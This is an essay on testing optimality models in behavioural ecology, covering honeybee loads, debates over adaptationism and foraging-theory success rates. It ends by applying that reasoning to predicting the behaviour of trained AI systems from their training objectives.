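In 1979 Lewontin and Gould extended the charge to evolutionary biology in general. According to *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm*, biologists divide an organism into separate traits and propose an adaptive story for each one. They recognize only one limit on perfection, the trade-off between competing demands, so they interpret even a suboptimal trait as a product of adaptation.

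Orians and Pearson's explanation may still be correct, since predators take many nestlings. But their data could not distinguish a bird that guards its nest from one that is not very good at choosing prey.

### Maynard Smith's defence

In his 1978 review, Maynard Smith answered Lewontin. He accepted that no experiment can test whether animals are optimal in general. A modeller assumes optimality to derive a prediction, then uses the prediction to test the model's specific hypotheses about currency, constraints and heredity. If the prediction fails, at least one of these hypotheses is wrong.

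He also accepted that the data that prompted a revision cannot confirm the revised model. The idea that the nesting birds return early to deter predators needs its own test. If it is correct, for example, the birds should bring larger prey when a mate is already guarding the nest.

Maynard Smith was similarly strict about evolutionary lag, the idea that a trait suits past conditions and has not yet evolved to suit present ones. Lack explained the gannet in this way. Maynard Smith accepted such explanations only where there was independent reason to believe that conditions had changed, such as records of a growing fish stock.

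In their 1990 survey, Parker and Maynard Smith distinguished general models from specific ones. A general model, such as the marginal value theorem, gives insight into a problem that many animals face, and usually predicts only the direction of an effect. A specific model includes measurements from one species and predicts a number. A mismatch with a specific model is more informative, because the measurements leave fewer possible sources of error. This defence works only if researchers follow up their mismatches, and a series of studies on honeybees shows what that involves.

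### Honeybees with part-filled crops

A honeybee carries nectar home in a pouch called the crop, and she often leaves the flowers with it only partly full, even though filling it would apparently let her deliver nectar faster if the flowers never ran out. Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, pointed out that nectar is heavy and that a bee must carry what she has collected on every later flight between flowers.

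Suppose that a bee visits *N* flowers and gets *e* joules of nectar from each. The energy she spends on the trip is roughly

C(N) = F + bN + dN²

Here *F* covers the journeys to and from the hive and her time inside it, and *b* covers flying to each flower and feeding there. The last term is the extra energy she spends carrying nectar. It grows with the square of *N* because she carries the first flower's nectar on every later flight, the second flower's on all but one of them, and so on.

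The model had two versions with different currencies. One was the net energy delivered per unit of time, (*eN* − *C*)/*T*, where *T* is the length of the whole trip. The other was efficiency, the net energy delivered per unit of energy spent:

(eN − C)/C = eN/C − 1

Efficiency is highest when *C*/*N*, which equals *F*/*N* + *b* + *dN*, is lowest. That happens when

N = √(F/d)

For flights of 20 seconds between flowers, the published averages give *F* = 1.84 J and *d* = 0.0050 J, so the most efficient load is 19 flowers. But the delivery rate is still rising when the crop is full, at about 55 flowers.

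| Flowers visited | Net energy delivered per second (millijoules) | Net energy delivered per joule spent |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 200 | 9.9 |
| 55 | 245 | 8.7 |

A bee that leaves after 19 flowers therefore gives up about 19% of the maximum delivery rate, while one that fills her crop gives up about 12% of the maximum efficiency. The predictions are so far apart that even a small experiment could distinguish between them.

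Schmid-Hempel and colleagues trained 12 bees to feed at three artificial flowers 30 metres from the hive. They refilled each flower after every visit and used a sliding cover to control how long a bee had to fly before she could land again. Average flight times ranged from about 4 seconds for some bees to 50 for others. The bees collected much smaller loads than the rate model predicted (P < 0.001), but their loads did not differ significantly from the efficiency model's predictions. The efficiency model still fit better when the researchers doubled or halved their estimates of the bees' energy use.

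The agreement is looser than the significance test suggests, because the test checks only the average difference between observation and prediction. The line fitted to the data implies that a bee with a predicted load of 10 flowers visited about 15, and one with a predicted load of 40 visited about 35, so the bees adjusted in the right direction but by too little. Such errors reduce efficiency only slightly. In the 20-second case, any load from 10 to 37 flowers gives at least 95% of the maximum efficiency.

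#### Explaining the new currency

So far, this resembles what Lewontin complained about. Many researchers had assumed that bees maximize their delivery rate, but the resulting prediction failed and a different currency fitted. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues suggested that efficiency matters because flying wears a bee out. Earlier work indicated that a worker can fly only so much before her flight metabolism deteriorates. The figures in the table imply that part-filled crops let her deliver 14% more over her lifetime if her working life ends after she has spent a fixed amount of energy, but that full crops let her deliver 23% more if it ends after a fixed time.

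The same three researchers admitted a year later that they had thought of this explanation after seeing the result. They argued that the model would be more convincing if it also worked in different circumstances. In *Central-place foraging in honey bees* (1986), Kacelnik, Houston and Schmid-Hempel applied the model to an experiment in which Josué Núñez had varied the flow of nectar and the distance to the hive, from 100 to 2,000 metres. His bees carried larger loads when nectar flowed faster and when the hive was farther away, up to about 1,000 metres.

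Both currencies predicted these trends, so the trends could not distinguish them. Kacelnik and colleagues tried a wide range of values for the extra energy a bee uses to carry nectar, and found which ones made each model fit. The rate model fitted only with values too high to be consistent with physiological measurements, while the efficiency model fitted with plausible values. The researchers called this a variant of "inverse optimality", in which the modeller infers an unknown quantity from the behaviour and then checks whether it is realistic.

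This was a real test, because the physiological limit came from outside the behavioural data and could have ruled out both currencies. But it was easier to pass than a prediction with no adjustable quantities, because Núñez had published his results before the model existed and the researchers could choose the best-fitting value below the limit. The one remaining discrepancy was that the model predicted full crops at every distance when nectar flowed fast, but bees within 600 metres of the hive did not fill theirs. Kacelnik and colleagues wrote that failing to reject the efficiency model did not prove it right.

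Núñez instead proposed that bees return early to exchange information about food sources with other workers. *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* supplies evidence against the efficiency account. For the same weight of nectar in the crop, bees used more energy when the reward rate was higher. If carried weight does not determine how much energy a bee uses, the term *dN*² is wrong, and so is the calculated optimum. A physiological measurement could therefore refute the efficiency hypothesis, contrary to what Lewontin's charge would suggest.

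Efficiency was first used as a currency to explain a failed prediction, and some researchers then based new models on it before the matter was settled. Higginson and Gilbert (2004) report that later work on foraging bees usually assumed that evolution had maximized efficiency, although biologists also regarded the rate of energy gain as important.

### Fitting the currency to the behaviour

The honeybee model can also show how easily a modeller could avoid failure. Suppose that both time and energy limit a bee's working life, so that each joule she spends shortens it as much as *k* seconds of work would. She should then maximize

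(eN − C) / (T + kC)

When *k* is zero this is the delivery rate, and when *k* is very large the best load is the same as for efficiency. The table gives the best load for 20-second flights.

| Value of *k* (seconds per joule) | Best load (flowers) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55 |
| 34 | 40 |
| 84 | 30 |
| Very large | 19 |

Every load between 19 and 55 flowers is optimal for some value of *k*. If a bee visits 30 flowers, a modeller can fit that result exactly by assuming that the bee maximizes a mixture of rate and efficiency with *k* = 84. Explaining loads below 19 flowers requires another factor, such as the value of information from the hive, which adds another adjustable parameter.

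Any behaviour, not just that of bees, maximizes some quantity that a researcher could write down, so finding one is not evidence for an optimality model. The claim that an animal maximizes a particular currency is testable only when something other than the behaviour fixes that currency. For the bees, a researcher could estimate *k* by making some bees work harder than others and recording how long they live, and then use that estimate to predict the loads of different bees.

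### A complete waste of time?

Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time*, argued that better experiments could not solve the problem. They listed their objections in what they considered decreasing order of importance.

Pierce and Ollason's main objection was that selection acts on an animal's total reproductive output, not on separate activities such as feeding. If an animal must watch for predators while it eats, there is no reason to expect either activity to reach its maximum. A modeller could redefine the activity as "feeding while avoiding predators", but Pierce and Ollason thought this made the reasoning circular, because only the result would show which activities to combine.

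They also denied that evolution solves problems. As the vertebrate eye evolved, its structure and its contribution to fitness both kept changing, so there was never one fixed problem for selection to solve. Even if selection tended towards optima, animals might not have reached them. The environment may change too quickly, the necessary genetic variation may be missing, or the animal may have to learn the optimal behaviour. Under some proposed learning rules, a forager would need infinite time to reach the patch residence time given by the marginal value theorem.

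Pierce and Ollason next argued that nobody can test for optimality. If a behaviour looks inefficient, the biologist may have mistaken its function, and if it looks efficient, it may serve another function badly. They noted that Maynard Smith had conceded that optimality is an assumption, and concluded that there can be no evidence for it. They also rejected his fallback position that researchers can at least test specific functions. In their view, a biologist can discover which features of the environment matter to an animal only by watching its behaviour, and can always choose the features that make the behaviour fit.

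The last objections concerned the experiments. Many tests broke the model's assumptions, for instance by using animals that search systematically to test a model of random search. Others tested predictions that rival models also made. Researchers also looked for agreement with the model, which is easier to find when the data are poor.

Pierce and Ollason used Cowie's study of great tits as their example of a failed test that became a success. The birds stayed longer in each patch than Cowie first predicted. He had assumed that searching and travelling used equal amounts of energy, and when he allowed for a difference, the predictions no longer differed significantly from the data. Pierce and Ollason said he should then have measured the energy the birds used, instead of accepting the fit.

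#### The reply

In the same issue, Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel replied that most of this attack was aimed at a straw man, because modellers had a more sophisticated view of organisms and constraints than their critics acknowledged. They also rejected the claim that fitness is a circular idea, because the word has a definite technical meaning in any particular model. In population genetics, for example, it is the measure of reproductive success that best predicts changes in gene frequencies. They agreed with some of the points near the end of the list but said these were not new.

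This division seems about right. Cowie's revision is open to Pierce and Ollason's objection, and Maynard Smith's own rule leads to the same conclusion, because the data that suggested the new assumption cannot also confirm it. Pierce and Ollason were also right that partial preferences have several possible causes, and that a biologist who names one needs evidence for it.

The more sweeping objections are weaker. State-dependent models measure both feeding and predation in terms of reproductive value, and such a model can be shown wrong. Behaviour other than the behaviour under test can also reveal what an animal perceives. In the timing experiments, for example, starlings left late, but their pecking showed that they knew when food was due. And an optimality model of the eye requires only that selection has recently favoured the same function for long enough to improve the current version,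 even if the eye had other functions earlier in its history.

Successful predictions can be evidence of optimality. A single fit proves little when the currency was chosen to produce it, but Hamilton's sex-ratio theory has succeeded often enough, with few free parameters, to make coincidence unlikely.

### Testing adaptationism across many traits

Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, thought that the argument had continued for so long partly because nobody had defined what was at issue. They separated three claims that a biologist might make about a trait:

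- natural selection played some part in its evolution;
- natural selection was an important cause of it;
- natural selection is enough to explain it, and the trait is the best of the alternatives available in that population.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. In the sickle-cell example, selection was clearly important, but most people do not have the protected phenotype, so the strongest claim is false. Orzack and Sober defined adaptationism as the view that the strongest claim is true of most traits above the molecular level. The success or failure of one model cannot settle a claim about most traits, so they proposed testing many traits in the same way and counting the results.

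A trait would have to pass two tests to count as optimal. The model's numerical prediction must agree with the data by ordinary statistical standards, and individuals must not differ significantly in how well they fit the prediction. Comparing individuals is necessary because their average can match the prediction even when the individuals do not, as in the fig wasp studies.

Orzack and Sober insisted on measuring fit numerically because verbal judgements of it are unreliable. Two biologists had looked at Werren's data on the second wasp to lay eggs on a fly pupa and praised the theory's "incredible precision", while a third saw "a great deal of scatter" around the prediction.

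#### Digger wasps and Nasonia

Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of published tests and found only two sets of studies that met both requirements. One concerned a digger wasp whose females either dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug. Jane Brockmann, Richard Dawkins and Grafen calculated the evolutionarily stable mixture of the two behaviours. In New Hampshire the observed mixture matched the prediction, and the females did not differ significantly from one another, so the behaviour counted as optimal. The model failed for a population of the same species in Michigan.

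The New Hampshire result is less secure than it looks because a female makes only about 12 of these decisions in her life. If she truly dug and entered equally often, an estimate of her tendency from those decisions would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way, so fairly large differences between females could go undetected. Orzack and Sober themselves warned that having too few observations per individual makes a verdict of optimality more likely.

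The other studies, by Orzack and colleagues, were of 12 strains of *Nasonia*, each bred from a single female. Most strains changed their sex ratios in the predicted direction, but the ratios did not match the predicted values, and the strains differed from one another. Orzack and Sober concluded that selection had been important but had not produced the optimum, probably because the genetics had prevented it. The phenotypic gambit assumes that this kind of failure will not happen, and averaging over all the strains could have hidden it.

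The honeybee study also shows why the second requirement is hard to meet. It measured individual bees, but each bee experienced a different average flight time. The experiment therefore could not separate differences between bees from differences between conditions, or show whether all the bees followed the same policy.

#### Counting the results

Orzack and Sober suggested that 40 or 50 suitable studies might settle the question. If 45 out of 50 traits turned out to be optimal, they would accept adaptationism.

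Such a count would depend heavily on the studies' sample sizes. Suppose the best sex ratio is 25% sons and the wasps produce 30%. A study of 100 offspring would miss the discrepancy nearly four times out of five, and the trait would count as optimal, whereas a study of 2,000 would almost always detect it, and the trait would count as a failure. Orzack and Sober asked researchers to standardize their sample sizes, which would make the verdicts comparable but not make them correct. As with patch residence times, the size of the error and of the resulting loss would be more informative.

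Biologists build optimality models for behaviour they already expect selection to have shaped, such as feeding and sex ratios, so even if 45 out of 50 models succeeded, we would learn little about most traits.

In 1996 Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher criticized the proposal as biased in favour of adaptationism. Revision could produce such a bias. A biologist whose model fails can try another currency or constraint, and then another, but few people go on revising a model that already fits. If biologists judge each trait by its latest model, failures will tend to turn into successes.

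Orzack and Sober anticipated part of this problem. They required an independent reason for any new constraint, and said that the revised model must also account for the differences between individuals. They expected later corrections to move many traits out of the optimal category, but saw no reason why mistakes at any given time should favour one side. That seems too optimistic when researchers search for errors after a mismatch but not after a match. The count would be fairer if they fixed the currency, the constraints and the acceptable margin of error before collecting their data, and recorded the original failure even when a later model succeeded.

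## How often the predictions held

Orzack and Sober wanted to count tests that all met the same strict standard. The best-known counts of foraging studies are much rougher. For their 1986 book, Stephens and Krebs tabulated 125 studies and found only 11 unambiguous matches between the animals' behaviour and the numbers a model predicted.

About 64% of the 125 studies did not try to test a quantitative prediction, which leaves about 45 that did. If all 11 fits came from those 45, the models succeeded in about a quarter of the quantitative tests. The 11 fits are 9% of all 125 studies, but that is not a success rate because it counts studies that made no such test. The other 34 or so tests probably include unclear results as well as failures.

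Stephens and Krebs also accepted each research team's interpretation of its own data, so Cowie's revised model of his great tits would count as a fit. Critics have disputed some of the 11 fits.

The models did much better on qualitative predictions, which specify only the direction of an effect. According to Green in *Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory*, Stephens and Krebs classified most tests of the diet model as supporting it at least qualitatively, and many studies of patches agreed qualitatively with the marginal value theorem.

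### Opposite verdicts on the same record

A 1987 collection of papers on foraging, edited by Kamil, Krebs and Pulliam, opened with two assessments of optimal foraging theory. Schoener concluded that tests had often verified the theory and that ecologists should pursue it further. Russell Gray, in *Faith and Foraging*, judged it a dismal failure.

Gray found that animals preferred the more profitable prey in over 75% of the relevant studies, as the theory predicted, but he dismissed this result because he thought the prediction was trivially obvious. Schoener replied that ecologists had not found it obvious before the theory existed, when they were mainly arguing about whether animals were selective at all.

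Schoener's reply shows that ecologists learned something from the theory, but not that animals maximize their intake rate, because cruder rules would also lead them to prefer profitable food. Suppose that 95% of studies would find this preference if animals maximized their intake rate, and 80% would find it if they followed a cruder rule. Each study that finds the preference then multiplies the odds in favour of rate maximizing by 95/80, or about 1.2. Suppose also that a numerical prediction would fit in half of all studies if animals maximized their rate, but in only 5% if they did not. One successful numerical prediction would then multiply the odds by 10, about as much as 13 studies that found the preference, and each failed prediction would roughly halve them.

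A preference for profitable prey is stronger evidence for an optimality model when the most profitable item is not also the largest or the easiest to notice. The shore crabs, for instance, chose mussels of intermediate size, so they were not simply taking the largest ones available.

Gray and Schoener also considered different evidence. Gray did not review tests of the marginal value theorem, which made the most successful prediction, that animals stay longer in a patch when travel between patches takes longer. He also went beyond feeding models to attack the idea that organisms are designed to fit their environment, which he traced from Aristotle through Christian theology to Darwin. A tendency to choose good food is weak evidence about whether animals are well designed, but it reasonably supports Schoener's more modest conclusion that the theory deserved further work.

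Krebs and Robin McCleery concluded that optimal foraging models performed remarkably well for such simple ones. Three years later, Pierce and Ollason applied a stricter standard. They argued that a single failed prediction makes a model false, however many others succeed, and wrote that no published test they had seen gave unequivocal support to any optimal foraging model. They compared later revisions of the models to the epicycles that astronomers added to circular orbits, which predicted the planets' movements accurately although the underlying model was wrong.

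Stearns and Schmid-Hempel complained in their reply that this attacked the role of theory in science generally. They had a point, since every simplified model makes some false predictions, and a biologist still needs to know which of its other predictions to trust. But Pierce and Ollason were right that a model's partial success does not show which of its assumptions are correct.

### Robust and fragile predictions

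The table brings together the results for different kinds of prediction, including some from outside the foraging counts.

| Prediction | What it specifies | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Animals stay longer in a patch when travel takes longer | Direction | Held almost everywhere; Stephens knew of two exceptions in 1990 |
| Animals prefer more profitable prey | Direction | Supported in over 75% of relevant studies |
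| Fig wasps produce a larger share of sons when two mothers share a fig | Direction | The share fell in only 2 of 33 data sets |
| A prey type's own abundance does not affect whether animals take it | No effect | Mixed |
| Hungry animals switch from avoiding variable food to preferring it | Reversal | Found in 10 of 35 studies |
| Animals take every item of a prey type or none | All-or-nothing choice | Consistently rejected |
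| Animals leave a patch at the calculated time | A number | Matched in 3 of Nonacs's 26 studies |
| Any quantitative prediction about foraging | A number | 11 unambiguous fits in 125 studies |

Stephens considers the effect of travel time perhaps the most general result of all the modelling in behavioural and evolutionary ecology since the late 1960s. In one of his two exceptions, travel time had no effect. In the other, it still had an effect when it should have had none, as in the starlings that relied on their last journey.

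He argues that the theory itself gives reason to expect some predictions to do better than others. In 1982 McNamara had argued that any model in which foragers maximize their intake rate predicts longer stays when travel takes longer, whatever the details of how they leave patches. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that a way of using patches brings *G* units of food and takes *T* minutes per patch, on average. Let the first way be best when journeys take τ₁ minutes and the second be best when they take a longer time, τ₂. Each way must then do at least as well as the other in its own conditions:

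G₁/(T₁ + τ₁) ≥ G₂/(T₂ + τ₁) and G₂/(T₂ + τ₂) ≥ G₁/(T₁ + τ₂)

Multiplying these together, cancelling the *G*s and rearranging gives

(T₂ − T₁)(τ₂ − τ₁) ≥ 0

Since τ₂ is longer than τ₁, *T*₂ cannot be shorter than *T*₁. The result does not depend on the shape of the gain curve or on what the forager knows.

Other predictions depend on such details. Stephens showed in 1985 that the all-or-nothing rule for diets fails if an animal's choices vary at all. In a model that Oaten published in 1977, the forager learns how good a patch is while feeding there, and Charnov's prediction that a forager should leave every patch at the same gain rate does not generally hold.

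Green's version of Oaten's model shows how much this learning can matter. His patches hold five prey on average but vary widely. Searching a whole patch takes one unit of time, and travelling to the next takes a tenth of a unit. A forager that has found *x* prey after searching for time *t* should expect to find more at a rate of

(x + 0.5) / (t + 0.1)

On arrival this rate is 5. If the forager finds nothing in the first tenth of a unit, the rate falls to 2.5, but if it finds one item, the rate rises to 7.5. A forager that ignored this information and searched every patch completely would find about 4.5 prey per unit of time, while one that used it optimally would find about 8.1, or 78% more. An animal can therefore depart from the basic model's prediction because it forages much better than that model allows. A count of quantitative fits would record this as a failure of the model, but it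 would not be evidence that selection had produced a poor forager.

Stephens's argument makes the mixed record less damaging to the theory, but it is partly hindsight. Krebs and his co-workers found partial preferences in great tits in 1977, eight years before Stephens showed how easily the all-or-nothing prediction could fail.

If many models share a prediction, its success does not favour one of them over the others. For example, an animal that always stayed in a patch 50% longer than the best time would still stay longer when travel between patches took longer. Stephens accepts this and concludes only that foragers tend to choose options that yield more food in less time. He once argued strongly for strict rate maximizing but gave it up, partly because animals respond to how variable food is and how soon it arrives.

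### Biases in the counts

Any overall success rate depends on which predictions researchers choose to test. Green points out that the diet model's most frequently tested prediction was that animals prefer profitable prey, and he was not surprised that it usually succeeded. Suppose that an easy prediction succeeds in 90% of tests and a hard one in 10%. The same theory would then succeed in 74% of tests if four-fifths of them concerned the easy prediction, but in only 26% if four-fifths concerned the hard one.

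The choice of species has a similar effect. Sih and Christensen found that the diet model works better for predators whose prey stay put, so a count with many mussel-eating crabs will show a higher success rate than one with many fish-eating birds. Biologists also tend to study animals that feed readily in captivity.

The published record probably overstates how often the predictions held, because some failures go unpublished, as Kacelnik and Bateson suspected for experiments on variable food. Publication bias can also work against the theory, since a clear failure of a famous model may be easier to publish than another success.

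Some apparent fits came from experiments that did not meet the models' assumptions. Dunning's *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models* compared studies of how birds choose and leave patches with the assumptions of the models they tested. At least some of the studies violated virtually every assumption he examined. For example, the rule of leaving after a fixed number of catches requires all patches to start with the same number of prey, which they rarely do. Such violations can produce false failures, but also false successes, because two wrong assumptions may cancel out.

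It can be unclear which model a result supports. In an early test of the marginal value theorem, Krebs, Ryan and Charnov compared the fixed-number, fixed-time and giving-up-time rules. They treated the giving-up-time rule as the best and thought their data were consistent with it. But Green notes that the version of the theorem in Stephens and Krebs's book allows only the fixed-time rule. Two reviews could therefore disagree about whether the same data support the theorem.

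#### Weak rivals

A model can also look successful because researchers compared it only with poor alternatives. Green's example is a 1987 model by Caraco and Gillespie, in which a web-building spider can either keep its web in one place or keep moving it regardless of how much it catches. Both options give the same average catch, but moving evens out the differences between good and bad sites. According to the energy-budget rule, spiders should therefore move when prey are plentiful and stay put when prey are scarce.

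Green calculated that a spider would do much better by staying where it had caught something and leaving where it had not than by always staying or always moving. For example, if half the sites give a spider an 80% chance of a catch each day and the other half give it a 20% chance, a spider that always stays or always moves has an average chance of 50%. One that leaves only after an empty day eventually spends 80% of its time at good sites, which raises its average chance to 68%. A study that compared only always staying with always moving could find support for the risk model without testing the better rule.

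Kamil's list of the main criticisms of optimization theory includes a related one, that the models' apparent numerical precision is misleading because the fit is often only qualitative. The counts support this criticism. A researcher who calculates a best stay of 11.5 minutes and then reports that animals stayed longer when travel was harder has tested only the direction of the effect, which many other models would also have predicted.

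#### Later reviews

Some later reviews, such as Nonacs's on patch residence times and Vander Werf's on enlarged broods, measured the size or direction of the errors instead of only counting how many predictions held. Such results are more useful than a success rate because a consistent error can point to something the model leaves out.

### How exact a prediction needs to be

Whether a prediction is good enough if it only gets the direction right depends on what it is used for. Many ecologists wanted to use foraging theory to help explain how predator and prey populations change. Stephens complained that advocates of this use had not asked how accurate the theory would need to be.

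A standard population model that Green discusses suggests that it may need to be quite accurate. Let *R*(*N*) be the rate at which each predator eats prey when there are *N* prey. In this model, predator and prey numbers return to equilibrium after a small disturbance only if *R*(*N*)/*N* rises with *N* near that equilibrium. This means that when prey become slightly more common, each predator's intake must rise proportionally more than the number of prey does.

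Suppose one predator's intake is *N*/(1 + *N*) and another's is *N*²/(1 + *N*²), where *N* is the number of prey in thousands. Both eat more when prey are more common, so a qualitative test would not distinguish them. But when prey increase from 250 to 500, the first predator's intake rises by only two-thirds, while the second's more than triples. If the equilibrium number of prey were in that range, the second predator's population would return to equilibrium after a disturbance, while the first's would swing more and more widely.

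Stephens concluded that if population models need this much precision, ecologists would learn more by first improving the theory of behaviour. Green wanted to start on the consequences for populations straight away, using models that specify how prey are distributed and how the forager searches for them.

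## Predicting trained AI systems from their training objective

Developers of AI systems write down what training maximizes, so researchers do not have to work it out, as biologists do for selection. Several researchers have therefore tried to predict a system's behaviour from that objective, much as an ecologist predicts a bird's diet by assuming that the bird maximizes its rate of energy intake.

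Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training usually starts with random parameters. The network processes some examples, a formula called the training objective scores the results, and an algorithm shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. These steps repeat many thousands of times. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word of a text, and it scores well if it gave a high probability to the word that came next. Many language models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and the algorithm makes behaviour that received a high score, or reward, more likely.

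### Matching the parts

| Part of an optimality model | Animal | Trained system |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Strategy set | Everything the network could do under some setting of its parameters |
| Quantity maximized | Fitness, or a currency | Training objective |
| Constraints | Anatomy, perception, habitat | Architecture (the network's design) and training data |
| Heredity | Genes, mating and mutation | Learning algorithm and starting parameters |

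McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) drew part of this parallel in *Embers of Autoregression*. The psychologist John Anderson had analysed minds in terms of a goal, an environment and computational limits, and McCoy and colleagues matched these to a model's training task, training data and architecture. They compared their approach to adaptationist explanation in biology, and cited Gould and Lewontin as a warning that such explanations can mislead.

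The last row of the table goes beyond their scheme. Learning resembles heredity in that it determines which possible behaviours a system can reach. The counterpart of the phenotypic gambit would be to assume that training finds the best available behaviour whatever algorithm the developers use.

In some respects the AI researcher is better placed than the biologist. AI researchers know the objective and can repeat the training with a different objective or different starting parameters, while biologists can run such repeats with microbes but not with great tits. However, learning can stall far from any optimum, and developers stop training when they run out of time or money. In Hammerstein's streetcar theory, a population that has stopped short of an optimum can move on when new mutations arise, whereas a network stops changing once its training ends.

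### Artificial foragers

The most direct test uses the marginal value theorem. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) placed simulated agents in a flat virtual world with two patches. Each step in a patch earned about 1% less reward than the one before, and entering one patch restored the reward in the other. During training, the distance between patches varied from 5 to 12 metres.

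The 12 trained agents stayed longer when the patches were farther apart, as the theorem predicts, but they overstayed by 15.8 steps on average. This figure probably understates the error, because the researchers calculated the best leaving time from the reward rate that each agent earned, and a lower rate gives a later leaving time. The agents' journeys averaged 58 steps. For journeys of that length, Charnov's condition gives a best stay of about 91 steps, whereas the agents stayed for 122. Even so, staying that long would reduce their reward by only about 2%.

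The theorem was also the wrong standard, because it assumes maximization of the long-run reward rate, whereas the agents were trained to maximize discounted reward. Discounting delayed rewards makes it worth staying longer in a depleted patch. When Wispinski and colleagues recalculated how long each agent should stay, using its own discount rate, the average error fell to 0.9 steps, which was not significantly different from zero. They had set the discount rates before training, so they did not choose the currency to fit the behaviour.

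Some errors cancel out in the average. Even by the corrected standard, the agents stayed significantly too long when the patches were 6 or 8 metres apart and left too early when they were 12 metres apart. Like the rats at the water spouts, the agents adjusted to distance in the right direction but by too little.

In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) gave three learning algorithms a similar task with the same reward. DreamerV2 learns to predict how its surroundings will change and practises on those predictions. The other two, PPO and R2D2, learn from experience without building a predictive model. The optimal stay under Charnov's condition ranged from about 24 steps for the shortest journey to 40 for the longest.

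DreamerV2 came close to these values but tended to stay too long. PPO stayed far too long at every distance, and its stays were longest where the optimal stay was shortest. R2D2 showed no sign of learning the task.

Fonseca and colleagues conclude that efficient foraging comes from the ability to anticipate, not from reward maximization alone. But Wispinski's agents had no explicit model of their surroundings and still came close to the best average stay for their objective. Fonseca's team also didn't tune the settings of any algorithm, so PPO and R2D2 might do better with other settings or more training. The results do show that predicting what an agent would do after 1.5 million steps of training required knowing how it learned as well as what it was rewarded for.

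### Errors left over from next-word prediction

Language models are harder to test in this way because people use them for tasks that look nothing like their original objective. In 2023 McCoy and his co-workers argued that the objective should still affect how the models perform. They predicted that a model would do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

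One such task is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Each coded message has only one correct decoding. A model that predicts text, however, is in effect looking for the output with the highest probability given the input, and by Bayes' rule

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term on the right measures how well a candidate sentence matches the coded message, and the second measures how common that sentence is in general. If the model could decode the cipher perfectly, the first term would be zero for every wrong answer and the second would not matter. Suppose instead that it decodes imperfectly, and the first term is 0.9 for the right sentence and 0.05 for a similar wrong one. If the sentences are equally common, the model gives the right one 18 times the probability of the wrong one. If the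 wrong sentence is 100 times more common, the model gives it more than 5 times the probability of the right one.

GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, decoded 51% of shift-cipher messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words was 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. It also decoded messages much better with a shift of 13 places than with a shift of 2, which is no harder but about 60 times rarer on the internet.

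The advantage for common tasks is weak evidence for the theory, since almost any learner improves with practice. A more demanding prediction was that the output's probability would affect accuracy more than the input's. When GPT-4 encoded messages, its accuracy fell only from 21% for likely inputs to 11% for unlikely ones. Practice alone does not obviously explain why the output's probability would have the larger effect.

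All these predictions depend on the limits of learning as well as on the objective. A perfect predictor of the next word would decode every message correctly, because the correct decoding is what should come next. McCoy's group predicted only which of two tasks would be harder, not how many errors a model would make. They also set aside the later training that makes a model follow instructions.

That later training soon became more important. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1 did much better than earlier models on rare versions of tasks, but its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. In the original tests, o1 did almost as well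 on rare tasks as on common ones, but the difference returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with the same letter.

They concluded that a full analysis must consider every kind of optimization that developers have applied to a system. This is reasonable, but it makes predictions from training objectives harder to test. If reasoning training explains the improvements and next-word prediction explains the remaining errors, some mixture of the two could fit almost any result, just as some mixture of rate and efficiency could fit any load a honeybee carried. Researchers could avoid this problem by training copies of a model with different amounts of each kind of training and predicting the errors in advance.

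*Strategy-Induct* (2026) looks for instructions that help models carry out a task. Its instructions improved decoding most for the less common shifts, perhaps because they told the model how to wrap around from the end of the alphabet to the beginning. Some of the errors on rare ciphers therefore depend on how a person words the request. The models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which newer systems have overtaken, so the study doesn't show how large the effect is in the strongest models of late 2026.

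### Learning as the rational use of limited resources

Language models can learn a new task from examples in a prompt without any change to their parameters, an ability called in-context learning. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues trained small networks on artificial tasks to find out when this ability appears (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025).

In one task, a network is shown a series of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next. It could memorize the urns used in training and infer which one the balls probably came from. Or it could estimate the proportions from the draws alone, which also works for urns it has never seen. Suppose training used only two urns, one with 80% red balls and the other with 20%, and three of the first four balls are red. A memorizing network would give the next ball a 76% chance of being red. A generalizing network that initially treated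 all proportions as equally likely would give 67%.

With a moderate number of urns, the networks first generalized and only later switched to memorizing, even though memorizing almost always scores better on the training data. A researcher who assumed that the networks simply optimize their objective would have expected them to memorize throughout.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by adding a preference for simple solutions. In a simplified version of their account, the network favours memorizing once

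n(L_G − L_M) > K_M − K_G

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the average prediction error of each method on the training data, and *K* is its complexity. The subscripts stand for generalizing and memorizing. If memorizing reduces the error by 0.01 per example but has 50 more units of complexity, it takes over after 5,000 examples. Suppose that doubling the number of urns doubles the extra complexity and halves the advantage in error. The switch then comes after 20,000 examples, four times as many. The full theory likewise predicted that the delay would grow faster than the number of tasks, and the experiments showed this.

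With three adjustable parameters, the theory predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly, including in conditions that the researchers had not used to set those parameters. Accurate predictions in new conditions are much stronger evidence than a fit to the original data. But the researchers chose the two competing methods after observing that networks moved between them, and nobody has a complete list of the methods available to a large language model.

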